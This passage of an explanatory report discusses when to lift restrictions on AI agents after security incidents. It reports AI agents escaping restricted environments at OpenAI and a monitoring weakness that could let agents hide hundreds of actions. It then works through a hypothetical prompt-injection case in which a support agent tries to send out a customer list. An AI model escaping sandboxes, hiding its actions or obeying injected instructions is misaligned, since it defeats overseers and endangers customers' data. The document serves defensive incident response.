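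| Independent review | The reviewer can see the evidence and answers for delay as well as harm | The reviewer has no reason to say yes |
| Staged return | Trouble appears while few agents are back | A rare fault appears only at full scale |

If nobody acts by a restriction's expiry date, the restriction lapses. OpenAI's August procedures include a deadline that defaults to caution instead. Forlini reports that staff must pause the training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A company can apply the same default to an expiry date by keeping the restriction past that date until somebody decides whether to lift it. That is the better choice when the restriction has little downside and the possible loss is large, provided that the pending decision goes to someone more senior each day.

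In September, OpenAI said it would restart training only after confirming that it had closed the gap behind the escape and carrying out more simulated attacks. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was a better basis for restarting than a set number of days without an incident, because the company actively looked for further flaws.

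Still, simulated attacks can't prove that no route remains. Even if 300 independent tests all pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Some causes also have no complete fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that ordinary plans for responding to security incidents rely on predictable behaviour and patchable flaws, and AI systems may have neither. A company can't patch away a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document, so it has to limit what the agent could do after being fooled.

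An outside reviewer is less likely to share the developer's impatience. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but in October the reviewers said they had not verified this, BNN Bloomberg reports. A review that finds flaws can justify a restriction, but someone must check the repairs before the review can be used to justify lifting it.

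Giving a reviewer the power to decide may create the opposite problem. A reviewer who would take the blame for a second accident but loses nothing from delay is in the same position as the official in the model. It is safer to ask the reviewer whether the repair works and leave the decision to someone accountable for both harm and lost work.

ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service firms, restored its cloud backup service in stages after a cyber attack in October 2026. It reported the attack and suspended the service on 17 October, and finished restoring it on 28 October. According to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026), customers got access to their backup data before the rest of the service returned, and some who needed it urgently got it first.

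Returning agents in stages limits the damage from a bad decision, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 days of an agent's work. If ten agents return for a week, they complete 70 days of work, and the chance of seeing the fault is 1 − e^(−0.07) ≈ 7%. With 200 agents, it would be about 75%. A first week without faults is therefore weak evidence that rare faults are absent, and the company should keep watching closely after all the agents are back, as Djaafara and colleagues proposed for Ebola.

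### Advice on restoring agents

Recent guidance covers restricting agents in more detail than restoring their permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends phased access, tested procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, and continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's independence. It also recommends an expiry timer on delegated authority. These principles are sound, but they leave each organisation to decide what evaluation result is good enough for an agent to regain its permissions.

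Security companies give more specific advice, but with less authority. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises against restoring an agent's full autonomy until staff have confirmed that its permissions are as narrow as possible and traced a test decision through to the log. It says they should then read the agent's decision logs every day for 30 days. The company's software generated this advice, which includes no evidence for choosing 30 days. But tracing a test decision is an easy way to find out whether the monitoring works before taking a lack of reported problems as a good sign.

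Kovrr, another security firm, stresses that reversing whatever the agent wrote while following bad instructions is harder than getting the service running again. If the agent changed customer records, those records stay wrong after the agent is clean, and other agents may act on them.

Restoring an agent's earlier settings may not restore its earlier permissions, because the connectors that link it to outside services, such as e-mail or a sales database, can change in the meantime. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, reported that the permissions of a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed within six weeks. After a long restriction, the company has to check what each connector now allows.

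### One connector in a company with 200 agents

A hypothetical case shows how the rules can work together. A company runs 200 agents, and 12 of them answer customers through a connector to the support desk. One morning the company finds in its log that an agent read a hostile instruction in a customer's message and tried to send the customer list to an outside address, but a filter stopped it.

The restriction covers the 12 agents that use the connector. The other 188 keep their permissions unless the logs show that they received something from those 12. Staff record the time, the agent and the connector, and save the hostile message as evidence before removing it from the support desk.

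The 12 agents may still read messages and draft replies, but the software blocks them from sending anything or changing shared records or memory. Staff send the replies. The software logs every blocked attempt, so the company can still detect another hostile message. The company enforces these restrictions with rules that the agents can't change and that apply in every permission mode.

Each restricted agent costs the company $100 a day in extra work, or $1,200 for all 12. A leak of the customer list would cost $500,000. The restriction is therefore worth keeping while the daily chance of a leak is above:

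$1,200 / $500,000 = 0.24%

Restricting all 200 agents would cost $20,000 a day. If the other 188 don't use the connector and received nothing from the 12, restricting them too would add almost no protection.

The head of customer support decides when the agents return. She is responsible for both the growing backlog of unanswered messages and any leak, so she has reason to avoid bringing the agents back too late or too early. The security team checks the repair but does not make that decision.

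She sets a deadline seven days away, on a working day. To renew the restriction, she has to write down what evidence is still missing. If she doesn't respond, the restriction stays and the question goes to her deputy that day and to the chief executive the next. A short overrun costs $1,200 a day, which is little compared with the cost of a leak.

The company can shorten its wait by searching for hostile messages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another one remains, and that it would trigger attempts at a rate of 0.2 a day. If the company only waits, it needs about 22 quiet days to bring the daily chance of a leak below 0.24%. If staff also spend a day searching all the stored messages, with a search that would find nine out of ten hostile ones, and find nothing, the odds that one remains fall tenfold. The company then needs only about ten quiet days. The search replaces almost 12 days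 of waiting, and an attacker can't defeat it by staying inactive.

While they wait, engineers change the connector so that an agent answering a message can read only that customer's record. The model may still obey a hidden instruction, but it no longer has the whole customer list to send. Before any agent returns, the security team confirms four things:

- The connector refuses requests for other customers' records.
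- The agents' memories and the shared records contain nothing left over from the attack.
- A harmless test attempt appears in the log and sets off an alert.
- None of 300 varied test attacks gets another customer's data out.

The search finishes on day 1 and finds nothing more. On day 7 the head of support renews the restriction because there have been only six quiet days. On day 11, after the tests have passed, two agents may send replies again, and the other ten follow a week later. If either of those two agents attempts something hostile, both go back under restriction and the count of quiet days starts again. Staff read the logs daily for another month, because two agents working for a week would probably not reveal a rare fault.

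The restrictions cost $13,200 for the first 11 days and $7,000 for the next week, or $20,200 in total. Restricting all 200 agents for those 18 days would have cost $360,000.

Within two weeks of the last agent's return, the head of support sends staff a short report. It covers the cause, the cost, the number of refused attempts, the reason for each decision to keep or lift the restriction, and whether the agents could have returned sooner. If the log shows that the software refused three more attempts to send out customer data, staff have evidence that the restriction had an effect. If the log shows none, the report should include that too, and the company can try a shorter wait next time.
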